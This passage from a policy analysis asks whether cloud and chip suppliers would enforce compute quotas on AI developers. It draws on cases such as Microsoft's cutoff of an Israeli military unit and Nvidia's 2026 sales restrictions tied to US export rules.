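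The best-known case of a large cloud provider cutting off a powerful customer concerned surveillance, not AI training. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

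Journalists discovered the breach. A Microsoft review published in May 2025 had found no evidence that the company's technology had harmed people in Gaza. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers. But once Microsoft knew what to look for, its business records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Although Microsoft did not know what the data contained, it knew enough about the quantity to have asked questions earlier.

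The unit also had alternatives to Microsoft. The Guardian reported that it had moved its data out of the Netherlands in early August and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft gave up only part of its business with the ministry and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

Amazon similarly shut down accounts linked to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, in July 2021, after Amnesty International published evidence that NSO was using Amazon's cloud.

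Data-centre landlords can also cut off a cloud company. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract in April 2026 and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. By then the US investigation was about two years old, and the landlord had a replacement tenant.

Cloud providers look for misuse that costs them money or harms their customers. In 2022 Google introduced a service that searches rented machines for cryptocurrency mining, which criminals often run on other people's accounts. A year later it offered some customers up to $1 million towards their computing charges if the service missed such an attack. These customers want Google to find the misuse, whereas a developer exceeding a compute quota would not want its provider to detect it.

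There appears to be no public case in which a cloud provider found through its own monitoring that a major AI developer had exceeded a legal compute limit, and then reported it. This absence is weak evidence about how providers would behave, because there was hardly any such limit to enforce until November 2026, and providers may have refused customers in private.

### Why suppliers became stricter

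Suppliers could have tightened their controls for several reasons, and the order of events helps to separate them.

| When | What the supplier did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed | Commerce's request for records in May |
| July 2026 | Nvidia removed more than half of its approved Asian customers | Charges over the Super Micro servers in March; pressure from Washington |
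| Early November 2026 | Nvidia reportedly set the 51% rule | Continuing investigation of Megaspeed |
| Late November 2026 | Nvidia halted shipments; sellers refused clouds with Chinese customers | Remote Access Rule, announced on 16 November |

Legal liability best explains the refusals in late November. Sellers had known for years that neoclouds rented chips to Chinese companies, but they began refusing those neoclouds within days of a rule that could make the sellers liable. The rule cannot explain Nvidia's measures in July, but older export law, the March charges and fear of new legislation might. Nvidia warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, could expose them and Nvidia to legal risk.

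Political pressure fits the earlier measures better. Constantin attributes the July list to pressure from Washington, and an unwritten rule is a convenient way to satisfy officials because a company can later drop it without announcing a change. Nvidia also had much to lose by annoying the government, which had let it sell H200 chips to China only a few months before. But political pressure and legal liability are hard to separate, because officials dissatisfied with a company can change the law.

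The leadership crisis came too late to explain most of what Nvidia did. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November. The July list and the 51% rule came before he resigned, and the shipment halt became public after he returned. Some in the industry had hoped he would apply the new rule less strictly, but the Financial Times' sources saw little sign of this. The scandal may have had an indirect effect, since BIS announced the rule four days after he resigned and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the whole company for the alleged smuggling.

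Suppliers could refuse orders at little cost because demand was plentiful. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said she expected Nvidia's results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. But demand was already high when sellers were supplying neoclouds with Chinese customers, so it cannot by itself explain why they stopped. The cost to Nvidia may also be larger than it first appeared. CNA reports that Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though this figure includes some sales in Taiwan and China, so it does not show how much the halted orders were worth.

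The most likely explanation is that suppliers acted because they faced penalties, and could afford to because chips were scarce and other buyers were waiting. A government that wanted suppliers to enforce a quota could create a similar threat by passing a law. The shortage would be harder to reproduce, because a quota on all large developers would itself reduce the number of waiting buyers.

### Chinese tenants and American developers

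The Remote Access Rule sets a threshold, but sellers responded by excluding a group of customers instead of measuring how much each one used. They reportedly require neoclouds to have no Chinese tenants. This approach would not work for a quota on American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic would each be entitled to an allowance and a supplier could not refuse them altogether. The supplier would have to fill their orders up to the limit and then stop, which requires the counting that sellers appear to have avoided in November.

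The customers that suppliers turned away also mattered much less to them than their largest American customers did. If the "thousands" of B300s offered for resale numbered 5,000, they would be worth about $375 million at the international price of $600,000 for eight. Nvidia's sales to hyperscale companies in the October quarter were 160 times that amount.

Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that the rule's exemption for American companies also protects the suppliers' biggest customers, including Google and Microsoft. Suppliers have therefore had to refuse competitors of their biggest customers, and could sell some of the withheld chips to those customers instead. Under a domestic quota, the biggest customers would themselves have to buy less.

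Quotas on American developers would probably also have less political support than export limits. When Nvidia refuses to sell to a Chinese company, it pleases the government that regulates it, and few American businesses object. An American developer that lost access to computing power could complain to Congress, sue its supplier and argue that the quota helped China.

Export controls also have not tested whether suppliers would limit their own use of compute. The exporter and the restricted user are normally different companies, so the exporter can comply by refusing to supply another company. To enforce a quota on itself, Google would have to stop its own researchers from using chips it had designed, paid for and installed. Nvidia would have to leave some of the cloud capacity it rents for its own research unused, or find another company to use it.
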